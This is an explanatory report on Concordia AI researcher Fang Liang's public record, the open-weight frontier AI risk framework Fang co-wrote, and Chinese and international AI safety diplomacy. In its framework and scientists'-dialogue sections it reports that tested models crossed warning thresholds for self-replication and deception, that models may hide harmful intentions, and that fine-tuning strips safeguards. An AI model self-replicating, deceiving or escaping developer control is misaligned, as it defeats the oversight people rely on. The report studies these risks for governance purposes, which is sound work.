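# Fang Liang's views on cooperation between China and other countries on AI safety

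## Who Fang Liang is and what Fang has said in public

Fang Liang (方亮) works on AI governance at Concordia AI (安远AI), a Beijing social enterprise that promotes AI safety in China and cooperation on it with other countries. AI safety here means preventing serious harm from advanced AI systems, whether through misuse or loss of control. China and other countries discuss the subject at government summits, at the United Nations, in talks between Beijing and Washington, and in Track II dialogues, where experts meet without speaking for their governments. Less visibly, developers, testers and lawyers in different countries also compare their domestic rules and methods.

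Fang's public work concerns safety guidance and risk management more than diplomacy. Concordia AI's (2024) summary of its July 2024 forum in Shanghai gives Fang's title as Senior Governance Lead. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) lists "Liang Fang" among five contributors from Concordia AI. Fang was therefore still contributing to the organisation's work in late 2026, though the list gives no job titles. The framework covers open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify. No biography of Fang turned up, so Fang's education and earlier career remain unknown.

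### Concordia AI and the people who speak for it

In the open-weight framework, Concordia AI describes itself as independent and mission-driven. It says it aims to secure the benefits of AI while helping the world prepare for catastrophic risks from frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Brian Tse founded and runs the organisation, which has offices in Beijing and Singapore. He was an investment banker at J.P. Morgan before turning to AI safety, according to *Brian TSE* (2025), his contributor biography from the Singapore Conference on AI (SCAI).

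Much of Concordia AI's output is research on how countries govern AI, including *State of AI Safety in China*, last published in July 2026, and a counterpart on Singapore, published in July 2025. It also tests models. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), a report by researchers at Shanghai AI Lab, a large Chinese research institute, thanks Concordia AI for running the biological and chemical risk evaluation and for its partnership on the framework behind the report. Since then, Concordia AI has built a platform that independently evaluates frontier models and tracks their risks over time. Its newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, reported results from the platform in 2026 showing that in May safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control stagnated, and that by August the platform's risk indices had risen severalfold.

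Concordia AI also holds events, which Tse usually leads. In December 2023 it ran a session on frontier AI at a governance forum in Hong Kong, with speakers from Anthropic, xAI, Tsinghua University and the Singapore government. Tse moderated both panels, one on what scientists and developers could do and one on what governments could do together. At the end of the session, Concordia AI released a draft report in Chinese on best practices for frontier developers, written with Shanghai AI Lab and two Tsinghua institutes. Concordia AI (2023) does not name Fang in its account of the session, and it credits the report only to the institutions.

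Tse also spoke for the organisation at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, and Concordia AI published a lightly edited transcript of the full remarks. Interviewers go to the same few people. Carnegie Council's podcast *The State of AI Safety in China*, from the same month, introduces Tse and Kwan Yee Ng as two of Concordia AI's leaders. Tse was also the guest on another podcast, The Cognitive Revolution's *Chinese AI*. In its coverage of the 2026 World AI Conference (WAIC), the Shanghai news outlet Sixth Tone quoted Tse on the risks that frontier models pose to critical infrastructure.

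Ng has the most clearly diplomatic role. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's profile *Kwan Yee Ng*, written when she was Senior Program Manager, she leads Concordia AI's engagement with the United Nations, the global safety summits and the Track II dialogues. She also helped write the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, an evidence survey that 75 experts oversee and 30 countries support. Concordia AI's *AI Governance in Singapore*, an event page from after July 2025, lists her as Head of International AI Governance. Jason Zhou, a senior research manager, also works on international cooperation, according to DigiChina, a Stanford University project on Chinese technology policy. Zhou came from the Beijing office of the US-China Business Council. Gabriel Wagner and Erik Lindblad signed the newsletter's 2026 issues on the talks between China and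 the United States.

Fang is seldom quoted on summits and foreign governments, perhaps because so many colleagues are assigned to them. That is a weak inference from job titles, since a person can hold firm opinions about the United Nations without working on it.

### The roundtable on safety guidance, July 2024

Fang's best-documented public appearance was on July 5, 2024, at WAIC in Shanghai. Premier Li Qiang had given opening remarks at the conference. Concordia AI held its Frontier AI Safety and Governance Forum there, and the speakers included the Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio and the former Baidu president Zhang Ya-Qin. The forum covered safety research, testing and guidance, as well as international governance.

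Concordia AI's staff divided the moderating according to their jobs. Duan Yawen, a technical programme manager, moderated the panel on research, Tse the one on testing and Fang the one on guidance. In the international part, Zhou moderated a conversation between Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment and Xue Lan of Tsinghua, and Ng moderated the panel that followed. Cuéllar and Xue were therefore answering Zhou when they acknowledged that the US and Chinese governments may have expected different things from their official AI dialogue. The reported topics of Fang's panel were mostly domestic: how much to spend on safety, what a national AI law is for, and which public body should keep track of accidents.

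Four talks came first, each on one country's approach to AI governance. Gaël Varoquaux, of the French research institute Inria and the France AI Commission, presented the commission's report and France's commitment to open-source development. He named four harms that France tries to prevent: misinformation, privacy leaks, bias and too much concentration of power in the AI industry. Ruimin He, Singapore's Chief AI Officer, advised policymakers to stay humble, consult experts, keep up with the technology and stop treating innovation and regulation as opposites. He also asked governments to cooperate on safety testing standards that work across borders, which was the most direct proposal for international cooperation in this part of the forum.

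Zhang Linghan, a law professor at China University of Political Science and Law who sat on a United Nations advisory body on AI, criticised governance that starts from risk. She said China's strategy starts from values, separates the immediate risks of AI from uncertain future effects, and weighs short-term needs against long-term ones. Mark Nitzberg, executive director of the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at the University of California, Berkeley, described an American approach that promotes the industry's growth while protecting public and economic interests. He said people misunderstand how regulation relates to innovation and confuse setting red lines for AI with pausing its development.

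Ji Weidong, a professor at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, and Wang Yingchun, deputy director of Shanghai AI Lab's governance research centre, then joined the roundtable. Ji supported putting one third of AI research and development into safety and assurance, and praised AI Verify, Singapore's open-source toolkit for testing AI systems. Wang explained the lab's "45-degree law", which says that AI capability and safety should advance roughly equally, following the diagonal on a graph of one against the other.

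The two proposals differ because Ji's concerns spending while Wang's concerns results, and equal results may take far more than a third of the budget. Zhou Bowen, who later became director of Shanghai AI Lab, had predicted at the Hong Kong forum that aligning models (getting them to act as people intend) would one day take more computing power than training them. In a talk earlier on the day of Fang's roundtable, Zhang Ya-Qin asked for only 10% of research and development to go to safety. Even people who agreed that developers spend too little on safety gave figures that differed by a factor of more than three.

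Zhang Linghan called China a "leading follower", meaning that its regulation has to foster AI technology and also set reasonable rules on who bears legal responsibility. She wanted the planned national AI law to serve as a "calling card" that explains the Chinese model of governance abroad. In October 2026, Concordia AI's newsletter was still reporting on experts' drafts of AI laws. Varoquaux spoke about open-source digital infrastructure and narrowing the digital divide. Nitzberg described CHAI's cooperation with the US AI Safety Institute, then the American counterpart to the government-backed bodies that test advanced AI elsewhere. He thought the institute could serve as a central body that tracks and measures adverse events.

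In Concordia AI's account, one Chinese professor recommended a Singaporean toolkit and another wanted foreigners to be able to read Chinese law, but none of the five proposed a treaty or a joint institution. These modest forms of cooperation fit what Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, on Ng's panel, called "safety in parallel". Sheehan thought national leaders might struggle to agree on AI safety straight away, so he wanted Chinese and American experts to compare best practices first to make a later agreement between leaders easier.

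Fang's role as chair shows that Concordia AI considered Fang the right person to chair a discussion of governance with senior Chinese, French and American guests, and that Fang heard their positions first hand. It does not show that Fang agreed with any of them. A chair introduces people, asks questions and decides who speaks next, and the spending proposals were too far apart for anyone to agree with all of them. Zhang Linghan's doubts about starting from risk also differ in emphasis from the document to which Fang later contributed, which has risk management in its title. The two are compatible, since a country may base its laws on values while its developers manage risks, but the contrast is a good reason not to attribute the panel's opinions to Fang.

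### The search for Fang's own words

Concordia AI's written summary attributes every argument at the roundtable to a panellist and does not quote Fang. Concordia AI also posted videos of the forum's speeches and remarks on its YouTube channel. These are the most likely place to find Fang speaking, although Fang's questions as moderator would probably reflect what Fang thought worth asking more than what Fang believes.

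Searches in Chinese and English, including for 方亮 together with 安远AI, found no signed statement by Fang on the summits, the United Nations, the scientists' dialogues or the talks between governments, and no article, interview or talk on other subjects. The searches may have missed material that is hard to locate. Fang may well have spoken at closed meetings or in Chinese venues that search engines cover badly, and organisations publish much of their writing without a byline.

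Fang Liang is also a common name, which makes articles harder to attribute. Nanjing Tech University's profile page *方 亮*, for instance, describes a professor of materials science with more than a hundred publications, many of them on polymers that return to an earlier shape. An article by a 方亮 is therefore useful here only if something else in it, such as the employer or the subject, points to the right person. The 2024 summary and the 2026 framework both meet this condition, because they place the name at Concordia AI and concern the governance of frontier AI.

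### Three kinds of evidence

The evidence of Fang's views on cooperation with China varies greatly in value. Fang's own statements and public roles would count for most. A signed article or a recorded answer would establish what Fang thought about a particular question on a given date. At present, this part of the record consists of a job title and one chaired discussion. Together they establish Fang's field of work, but they don't show whether Fang is hopeful about the summits or what Fang would ask of foreign governments.

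The documents that Fang co-wrote are more informative but need more careful reading. People who put their names on a text can normally be assumed to accept its main points. But the open-weight framework has eight named contributors, five from Concordia AI and three from Z.AI, a large-model developer that grew out of Tsinghua University, and the list does not show who drafted what. A text that a safety organisation and a developer write together is also likely to contain compromises, and a contributor may have argued against a sentence that the others kept. Fang's contribution to the framework is therefore not enough to show that Fang personally holds a particular recommendation in it. If the same idea appeared in several documents with Fang's name on them, that would be stronger evidence of a settled view, though still indirect.

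Concordia AI and its other staff have produced by far the largest body of material, and it deals most directly with summits and diplomacy. It is useful background on the proposals that circulate where Fang works and the obstacles Fang's colleagues have run into, but it is not evidence of Fang's own opinions. Tse's speech in Seoul, for example, shows what Tse thinks and, because Tse spoke as chief executive, what Concordia AI argued there. The public record does not show how much of it Fang agrees with.

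## The risk management frameworks Fang helped to write

The open-weight framework, which Concordia AI and Z.AI published in November 2026, is the only document known to name Fang as a contributor. It advises companies on whether and how to release powerful models. Many of its concepts come from earlier Chinese documents, one of which built on an American company's policy.

### The earlier documents

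The first was the 2023 draft on best practices, which also described relevant policies in China and abroad. Concordia AI hoped that other institutions would use it to make their models safer. Nothing connects Fang with the draft. At the Hong Kong session where Concordia AI released it, Michael Sellitto of Anthropic presented the company's responsible scaling policy, under which Anthropic tightens security as its models become more dangerous. Sean ÓhÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University cautioned that frontier models might not be suitable for open release.

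A year later, *Towards AI-45° Law* (2024), a paper by researchers at Shanghai AI Lab, extended Anthropic's idea. It proposed a "yellow line", an early-warning threshold that a model reaches before it becomes dangerous enough to cross a red line. Models would need only basic tests until they crossed the yellow line, and much stricter ones after that. The researchers thought scientists first had to agree on what the risks are and where the lines should be.

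Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI built these lines into their *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, which appeared as version 1.0 in 2025 and version 2.0 in July 2026. The Cognitive Revolution describes the first version as China's first comprehensive framework for severe risks from general-purpose models. A red line in the framework is an outcome that must not happen. When the lab tested 18 Chinese and foreign models against version 1.0, none crossed a red line or the yellow line for cyberattacks. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* shows that most crossed the yellow line for persuasion and manipulation. Some reasoning models crossed the yellow lines for self-replication or deception.

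Duan Yawen of Concordia AI is an author of that test report, but Fang is not an author of the report or its February 2026 update. Both reports apply the framework, so Fang may still have worked on the framework itself, but no source found so far connects Fang with version 1.0 or 2.0.

### Why open release changes the problem

Many of the measures in version 2.0 only work if the developer keeps control of its model. A company that runs a model on its own servers can check who its customers are, watch for abuse and withdraw the model if something goes wrong. It can do none of this with an open-weight model. Tse and colleagues therefore identified the measures in version 2.0 that depend on the developer's control and looked for replacements.

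A company can release a closed model's weights later, but it cannot recall weights that people have already downloaded. It also cannot see how they use the model. Users can remove the safeguards by fine-tuning the model (training it further on a small set of examples). In one study that Tse and colleagues cite, fine-tuning on only ten unrelated examples defeated the best methods for removing dangerous knowledge from a model. Users can even weaken a model's safety training by accident when they fine-tune it on harmless data. If the developer finds a flaw, it can publish a corrected version, but nobody has to install it.

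Open models are also widely used. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* reports that in late 2025 they accounted for about a third of the text processed through OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many models.

Fang and the other contributors do not oppose open release. They credit it with making independent audits and safety research easier, letting hospitals and other users keep sensitive data on their own machines, and spreading the benefits of AI beyond a few rich countries and companies. Their framework applies only to models at or near the frontier, so that developers of the many weaker open models do not have to meet the same requirements.

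### The six stages

The framework has the same six stages as version 2.0. The first is risk identification, in which the developer looks for ways that open release could make misuse or accidents worse. The developer then sets risk thresholds, the boundaries of unacceptable risk that determine whether and how it may release the model.

Risk analysis, the third stage, starts before training. Developers should estimate how much more dangerous the model would be without its safeguards, a gap that tends to widen as models grow. Before release, they should attack their own model, for instance by fine-tuning it for biological or cyber misuse, to find out what a capable adversary could get from it. They should also compare it with tools that are already available. Tse and colleagues call the difference "marginal risk", which is small if the model only repeats what anyone can already do easily. After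 release, developers must rely on indirect signs, such as how people abuse similar closed models.

The fourth stage, risk evaluation, assigns the model to one of three zones:

| Zone | When a model belongs there | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|
| Green | The remaining risk is broadly acceptable, even if someone strips out the safeguards | Publishes the weights, with documentation and monitoring |
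| Yellow | The risk is tolerable only with further protection | Releases the model in stages or to approved users, or offers it as an online service while it decides about the weights |
| Red | The model crosses a red line | Suspends or postpones the release and evaluates the model again |

Open and closed models differ most in the yellow zone. A company can often manage a closed model in this zone by checking customers and filtering requests, but neither protection works once a model's weights are public. If an open model is found after its release to belong in the red zone, the developer cannot withdraw it, and other organisations have to limit the damage.

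Risk mitigation therefore has to start earlier. Tse and colleagues consider filtering dangerous material out of training data to be one of the most durable defences, since nobody can reactivate knowledge that a model never acquired. In recent studies, models trained this way resisted harmful fine-tuning much better and did no worse on unrelated tasks. But a user can still supply the missing information in a prompt or through a search tool.

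The last stage, risk governance, extends responsibility to the companies that adapt, host or build on a model. Platforms such as Hugging Face and its Chinese counterpart ModelScope are particularly important because they can still control access to the copies they host. Tse and colleagues do not settle who is responsible when somebody modifies a model after release and causes harm with it.

### Four dimensions and a hypothetical example

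Tse and colleagues consider four dimensions when setting thresholds. The deployment environment is where the model runs, including the rules and oversight that apply there. The threat source is whoever or whatever could cause harm, from criminals to a fault in the model. Enabling capability means the skills that make the harm possible. Societal resilience is a society's ability to withstand the harm and recover from it. A model crosses a threshold when the first three dimensions together exceed societal resilience.

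For example, suppose a company trains a model that is very good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and can either offer it as a closed online service or publish its weights.

A company that offers the model as a closed service runs it in one environment, where it filters requests and looks for suspicious patterns. If the model is open, banks, universities or criminals may run it themselves, with whatever oversight they have in place.

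There are also more threat sources when attackers can get the weights. An attacker who uses the closed service risks losing the account, which isn't a risk for one who has the weights. Retraining a very large model takes expensive hardware and expert staff, so at first the danger comes mainly from well-resourced groups. But once one of them publishes a copy without safeguards, people with little skill can use it too.

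The company can measure the closed model's enabling capability with all its protections on, but for the open version it has to consider what an expert team could get out of the weights after fine-tuning. The open version therefore counts as more capable, even though the two have identical weights.

Societal resilience might be a reason for open release, because banks and software makers could run the model on their own systems and repair flaws before criminals find them. This helps only if they work faster than the attackers, who can download the model on the same day.

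In this example, the closed service might be tolerable while the open model crosses the threshold. The red line is the same for both, since a devastating cyberattack is equally unacceptable from either. But the open model can reach that line at a lower measured capability, so Tse and colleagues want to set the results that trigger further evaluation more conservatively for open models. They admit that the contrast is less clear in practice, because some companies let customers fine-tune closed models, which can override safeguards. They also think thresholds for open models could rise over time if their user community gets better at finding and fixing problems.

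The framework contains no numerical thresholds of its own and relies on developers to make an overall judgement. This makes it adaptable, but two careful developers could apply it to the same model and reach different conclusions.

### The staged release of GLM-5.3

Z.AI had already used a staged release for its model GLM-5.3. The company announced the model on August 14, 2026, and let selected security partners evaluate it before giving others access, citing its potential for misuse. Semafor's *Anticipated release of China’s Z.ai model sparks cybersecurity fears* (2026) reported that the weights would be released two weeks after the announcement, on August 28. Tse and colleagues cite the release as an example of staged access. The example is relevant, but Z.AI helped write the framework that cites it.

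*China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026), a digest on the website ChinaTechNews, quotes an unnamed governance researcher at Concordia AI on Z.AI's delay of GLM-5.3's open release. The researcher said that, to their knowledge, this was the first time a Chinese lab had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds. The researcher could be Fang, but the description also fits several colleagues, so this report does not attribute the remark to Fang. The digest also says that Z.AI screens risky requests, monitors the model's work and has trained it to refuse malicious tasks. Of these protections, only the training remains after someone downloads the weights, and fine-tuning can undo it.

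### What the framework means for cooperation

The document came out of exchanges between Chinese and foreign experts. Concordia AI co-hosted a workshop on open-weight risks in Paris in 2026, at the conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, and another at WAIC in Shanghai with the research organisation FAR.AI. Stephen Casper, lead author of a survey of unsolved technical problems in open-weight safety, commented on the framework. A Chinese developer then put its staff's names on the framework, which suggests that companies and safety organisations can agree on a detailed procedure while governments are still discussing general principles.

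Its evidence is also international. Tse and colleagues rely on the preliminary report of the United Nations' scientific panel on AI, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* and the *Singapore Consensus*, a set of global research priorities for AI safety. They also use European Union rules, British government research and Chinese guidance from TC260, the national standards committee for cybersecurity. Their text names version 2.0 of TC260's AI safety framework, but their bibliography lists version 3.0, from September 2026. As Carnegie Endowment (2025) explains, TC260 wrote version 2.0 partly in response to the worldwide spread of open models, and added material on the misuse of AI for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. A developer that follows this advice would therefore use ideas that experts in several countries already know.

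Some proposals from outside China have reached similar conclusions separately, without a treaty. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a European proposal, recommends tiers of open release based on a model's demonstrated safety and the context of its use.

Tse and colleagues cite the UN panel's argument that the world urgently needs shared, standardised thresholds, and add that nobody has yet defined thresholds specific to open-weight models. They do not say which body should set these thresholds. They mention shared early warnings and responses to incidents, but they mean sharing across the open-model ecosystem. They propose no treaty, summit decision or joint institution, and address their advice mainly to developers and platforms. Governments could presumably use the framework as a starting point for negotiations, but Tse and colleagues do not ask them to.

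Shared thresholds would also be difficult to set under their own method. If a country's resilience affects how much risk is acceptable, a model may be acceptable in a country with strong cyber defences and too dangerous in one without them. But publishing the model's weights makes it available in both countries. Governments would have to either protect the least prepared country, which could block many useful releases, or accept that some countries will bear more of the risk.

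Once a developer in one country releases a model with a dangerous capability, a developer elsewhere can say that a similar model adds little marginal risk. Tse and colleagues warn that small increases in risk can add up over successive releases, and they want developers to review their thresholds periodically. But a company can review only its own decisions, which is a good argument for common thresholds across borders.

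### Voluntary guidance and the missing risks

The framework is voluntary, and no authority checks the results. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* describes an earlier case in which DeepSeek and Alibaba released open models soon after a developer of similar models had presented its safety evaluations. Neither company published comparable tests. Both may have had good reasons to consider their models safe, but without a common standard, outsiders had to trust them. The new framework could become such a standard if many developers adopted it and let outsiders check their work.

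Governments have not filled the gap. Tech Policy Press' *will china crack down on open weight models* infers from the open distribution of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 that Beijing did not consider the risk unacceptable. *China’s AI rise is powered by open-weight models* (Shen, 2026) quotes analysts who thought the rules might soon change as Chinese models approached the frontier. In October, though, Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* said that new Chinese export controls on AI did not mean the end of open weights. In the United States, the White House's voluntary reviews cover certain closed models but reportedly not open ones, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. The American reviews and the framework therefore focus on different kinds of model.

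Critics also doubt that staged release is enough. Henry Papadatos of the non-profit SaferAI told The Next Web that the industry should not open-source dangerous capabilities at all. Hugging Face had used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a security breach, and its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argued that systems that stop one attack can stop many more. Papadatos replied that a hospital cannot change its tactics within a week, as a ransomware gang can. Tse and colleagues treat the outcome of this race between attackers and defenders as an open question. If Papadatos is right, openness adds less resilience than its supporters hope, and far fewer capable models should be in the green zone.

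The largest omission from the framework's risk identification is loss of control, in which an AI system acts against people's wishes and they cannot stop it. The website of the parent project, AI45Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, lists it as one of four risk domains. Tse and colleagues leave it out, along with systemic risks, because they see no substantial evidence that open release makes either worse than closed release does. They promise to add both if such evidence appears. They still keep the parent framework's red lines for loss of control, and they want developers to disclose how they monitor a model's reasoning, because a model might hide harmful intentions behind harmless answers.

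Nobody appears to have published an objection to this omission, but the document is only weeks old. There is some evidence against the omission, though. In the update of *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, researchers at Shanghai AI Lab report that models became dishonest in unrelated areas when as little as 1 to 5% of the training data was contaminated. Anyone can train an open model on bad data, deliberately or by mistake, and its developer cannot switch off the copies. This is not proof, because customers can fine-tune some closed models too, and a dishonest model is not necessarily uncontrollable.

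Fang and the co-authors still apply an uneven standard of evidence. They ask developers to assume the worst about misuse because a release can't be undone, but for loss of control they wait for evidence of added danger. If that evidence comes after a release, it will be too late to undo that release too.

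## What Concordia AI has argued about summits, the UN and government talks

Concordia AI and several of Fang's colleagues have taken public positions on AI diplomacy. Each position represents only whoever stated it and is not evidence of what Fang thinks.

In early 2024, Jason Zhou, Kwan Yee Ng and Brian Tse set out the broadest programme in *To Prevent an AI Apocalypse, the World Needs to Work With China*, an article for The Diplomat. They thought countries agreed most about frontier AI, because cyberattacks, biological weapons and models that escape human control threaten everyone. The main obstacle they named was some Western officials' belief that AI is a race only one country can win. They admitted that nobody yet knew which joint projects would work.

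They recommended that governments agree on joint measures, compare their domestic rules, support joint safety research and share the benefits of AI with poorer countries. They mostly asked questions about joint measures, such as which standards should be international and whether developers could agree on when to slow down or pause. They were more definite about comparing rules. Two US senators and a group of Chinese legal experts had separately proposed similar provisions on oversight, licensing and incident reporting, so each side could learn from the other's draft. They also cited scholars' support for spending at least a third of AI research funding on safety and governance. Ji Weidong later made a similar proposal on Fang's panel.

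### Bletchley, Seoul and Paris

The first global AI safety summit took place at Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023. A Chinese vice minister and the US commerce secretary shared the stage, and both countries signed the Bletchley Declaration on frontier AI risks, along with the European Union and 25 other countries. Tse, who was invited to the summit, later joined Zhou and Ng in calling for the next summits to build on the declaration by turning shared concern into joint action.

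Tse tried to do this at the Seoul summit in May 2024, where Concordia AI was one of ten academic and civil society organisations present. According to Concordia AI's transcript, he asked for three things in the ministers' session.

The first was an international list of red lines. Tse suggested starting from the dangers identified in the Bletchley Declaration and from five red lines that Chinese and Western scientists had agreed on in Beijing, including deception and autonomous replication. He also wanted the international scientific report on AI safety to cover the misuse of chemistry as well as biology.

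He then asked for a testing network covering every major centre of AI development, so that the world would learn early if a model anywhere was approaching a red line. To show that China could take part, he mentioned a think tank and two state-funded laboratories that already tested for threats such as cyberattacks. Finally, he asked for response protocols, under which the developer of a model that crossed a threshold might have to do more safety research and keep the model under human supervision until it proved safe.

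The three requests depend on each other, because testers need to know what to look for and a warning is little use if nobody has to act on it. But Tse did not say who would decide that a model had crossed a threshold, or who could force a developer in another country to respond. Governments would probably find it harder to grant those powers than to agree on a list of red lines.

At the Paris summit in February 2025, governments moved further from such a system. China sent a vice premier, a much more senior official than it had sent to Bletchley, and signed the final statement with about 60 others. The United States and Britain did not sign. In *AI Safety in China #19* (2025), Concordia AI credited the summit with promoting development and cooperation but regretted that, unlike the Bletchley and Seoul summits, it produced no concrete safety protocols. It took this as a sign of how hard global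 consensus is to reach.

### China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes

The Paris summit's most lasting result for China may be the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which a group of Chinese universities, state-backed laboratories and government-affiliated think tanks launched at a side event. Xue Lan of Tsinghua University presented it as China's counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes and as a channel for international dialogue.

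Concordia AI thought CnAISDA could make it easier for those institutes to work with China, but asked what its domestic mandate was, how it related to the government and how well it could test models. In July 2025, an official of China's economic planning agency partly answered the question about the government, saying at WAIC that institutions had set up CnAISDA with government support. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) calls this the first public confirmation by an official.

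Support does not amount to a mandate, however, and a foreign institute that wants to run joint tests needs to know whether CnAISDA can get access to a company's model before release and whether anyone must act on the results. CnAISDA's first big public event after its launch was a session at that conference, where Chinese companies' updated safety commitments came out. Signatories now promised to join global dialogues and exchange methods of assessing risk. But the new text no longer mentioned AI agents and robots, and Concordia AI found the companies' published practices rather generic.

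Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* predicts that a new international organisation proposed by Beijing will replace CnAISDA as China's main vehicle for AI safety governance.

### The United Nations and China's proposed organisation

Premier Li Qiang announced that proposal at WAIC in July 2025. The body, now called the World AI Cooperation Organization, would tentatively have its headquarters in Shanghai. Its stated aims were to promote innovation, narrow the gap between rich and poor countries, and coordinate governance. Concordia AI thought it could become a significant part of Chinese diplomacy but saw too little detail to judge. That autumn, after President Xi Jinping repeated the proposal, Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* still described its timeline, leadership and structure as unclear.

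China says the organisation could complement two new UN bodies that it also supports, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel's 40 scientists, chaired by Yoshua Bengio and Maria Ressa, published a preliminary report in July 2026, according to Phillips in *The United Nations' first scientific report on AI*. Governments and others use the dialogue to discuss cooperation and compare practices. The General Assembly set it up through resolution 79/325, according to the United Nations' *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward*.

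Concordia AI sees the American position as the greatest obstacle. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Security Council in September 2025 that the United States would "totally reject" any attempt by international bodies to centralise control of AI. The United States took part in the Global Dialogue in 2026, but only at working level, and its representative spoke mainly about AI adoption and economic growth.

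Governments also want different things from the UN than safety researchers do. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* describes the consultations before the Dialogue, which drew over 1,500 submissions. Governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. Concordia AI had noticed that China's ministerial meeting in 2025 also seemed to concentrate on the needs of developing countries. A UN process would lose many of its members if it neglected those needs, but concentrating on them might delay discussion of red lines for years.

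In its newsletters, Concordia AI assesses the UN bodies more than it advises them. Its staff made their clearest recommendation in The Diplomat, where Zhou, Ng and Tse wanted the UN's Summit of the Future, like the safety summits, to build agreement on joint measures.

### The scientists' dialogues

Scientists have found it easier to agree. The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), which began in 2023, bring together leading researchers. *International Dialogues on AI Safety* lists Andrew Yao of Tsinghua as a signatory of the IDAIS statements from Oxford, Beijing and Venice.

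Tse took part in the fourth meeting, in Shanghai in July 2025, and signed its statement. The signatories asked developers for assurances that their models are safe, and called for verifiable global red lines for AI behavior and more research on systems that are safe by design. Concordia AI noticed a change of tone from earlier statements, which had placed most of the danger in the future. In Shanghai, the signatories said that some existing systems could already undermine their developers' control, and tended to do so.

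The fifth meeting took place in London in April 2026. Searches did not find its statement, so its requests and any role Concordia AI had in it are unclear.

These meetings can produce specific proposals because participants don't have to commit their governments to anything. Their influence depends on someone taking the proposals elsewhere, as Tse did when he used the Beijing red lines in Seoul. Geoffrey Hinton, who signed the Shanghai statement, also met Shanghai's party secretary and a vice minister of science that month. But the official accounts mention safety only in general terms, so it is hard to tell whether they discussed the red lines.

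### The talks between Washington and Beijing

The American and Chinese governments first held official talks on AI in May 2024. Later that year they agreed that humans should keep control over nuclear weapons. They did not formally discuss AI risks again until Donald Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, when the two presidents agreed to set up a new dialogue.

Gabriel Wagner and Erik Lindblad analysed the agreement in Concordia AI's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* (2026). They thought it could lead to more substantial progress, depending partly on the agenda and participants, which were still unclear. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted to keep powerful models away from non-state actors. China's ambassador spoke of a "race to the top" on safety, which Wagner and Lindblad took as a hint that Beijing might discuss more than non-state actors' access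 to models.

Most of their analysis reports what Chinese scholars wanted. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua considered a sweeping agreement unrealistic and suggested technical exchanges on testing, joint or parallel exercises, and a way to communicate about incidents. Her colleague Sun Chenghao wanted to extend the nuclear agreement to Britain, France and Russia. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University also supported incident reporting, but warned that China would not accept risk assessments designed by the United States alone. She did not want security used as an excuse to restrict open-source models or scientific exchange.

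The scholars' more modest proposals made the most progress. In September 2026, Lim and Kok (2026) reported in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* that negotiators had proposed a notification system for AI incidents that threaten national security. Days later, Trump and Xi agreed on a channel for incidents and a regular dialogue, with the next round due by November, according to Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026). The White House said both leaders had agreed to call AI "super intelligence". Lee (2026) pointed out in *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* that neither side agreed to slow development. China's foreign ministry had already dismissed American calls for a slowdown as "fearmongering".

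An incident channel works only if both governments know what to report. In September 2025, TC260 issued guidance that sorts AI emergencies into four levels of severity. The top level includes large-scale misinformation that threatens national security. American officials might not regard that as an AI safety incident, and they might well want to hear about loss of control, which the guidance does not mention. Concordia AI nevertheless saw emergency response as an area where countries could learn from each other and coordinate. In July 2025, it co-hosted a workshop on early warning and crisis coordination with partners including the Carnegie Endowment and Tsinghua.

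According to Lee, Xi used the September visit to call for joint action against the misuse of AI and said that AI must stay under human control, while Trump said afterwards that he still intended to outpace China. Wagner and Lindblad wrote about the talks again on October 15, in a newsletter issue on what would come next. Concordia AI had reported in 2025 that Xi said that year that AI would be on the agenda of the 2026 Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation leaders' meeting in Shenzhen.

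None of these statements by Concordia AI or its staff sets out a position on direct talks between Britain and China.

### Whether to start with practice or with agreement

The experts at Concordia AI's 2024 forum disagreed about where cooperation should begin. Matt Sheehan preferred his expert-led "safety in parallel" to "safety by agreement", in which national leaders must first agree on terms.

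Robert Trager of Oxford University wanted international standards only where they are needed, and a reporting system to encourage countries to adopt them. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences wanted the UN to create a central AI office similar to the European Union's. Duncan Cass-Beggs of the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, proposed a framework convention, in which governments agree on broad principles and negotiate detailed protocols later. Concordia AI does not take a side in its summary of the forum.

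Sheehan's approach can continue when governments aren't speaking to each other. The 2025 workshop on early warning, for example, took place during the two-year gap in official talks. But under this approach, neither country can be sure what the other is doing, and a developer that falls behind on safety faces no consequences from abroad. Trager's reporting system addresses that problem, but governments would have to agree on the standards and reveal how well their companies meet them. Zeng's office would need the most political support, and the American position makes it the least likely of these ideas for now.

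Concordia AI's staff have recommended parts of several approaches. Zhou, Ng and Tse proposed an exchange of domestic rules, which is close to Sheehan's idea, while Tse's testing network and response protocols would need agreements at least as demanding as Trager's. These proposals are compatible if experts work out the tests first and governments adopt them later, but models could reach a red line before the governments are ready.

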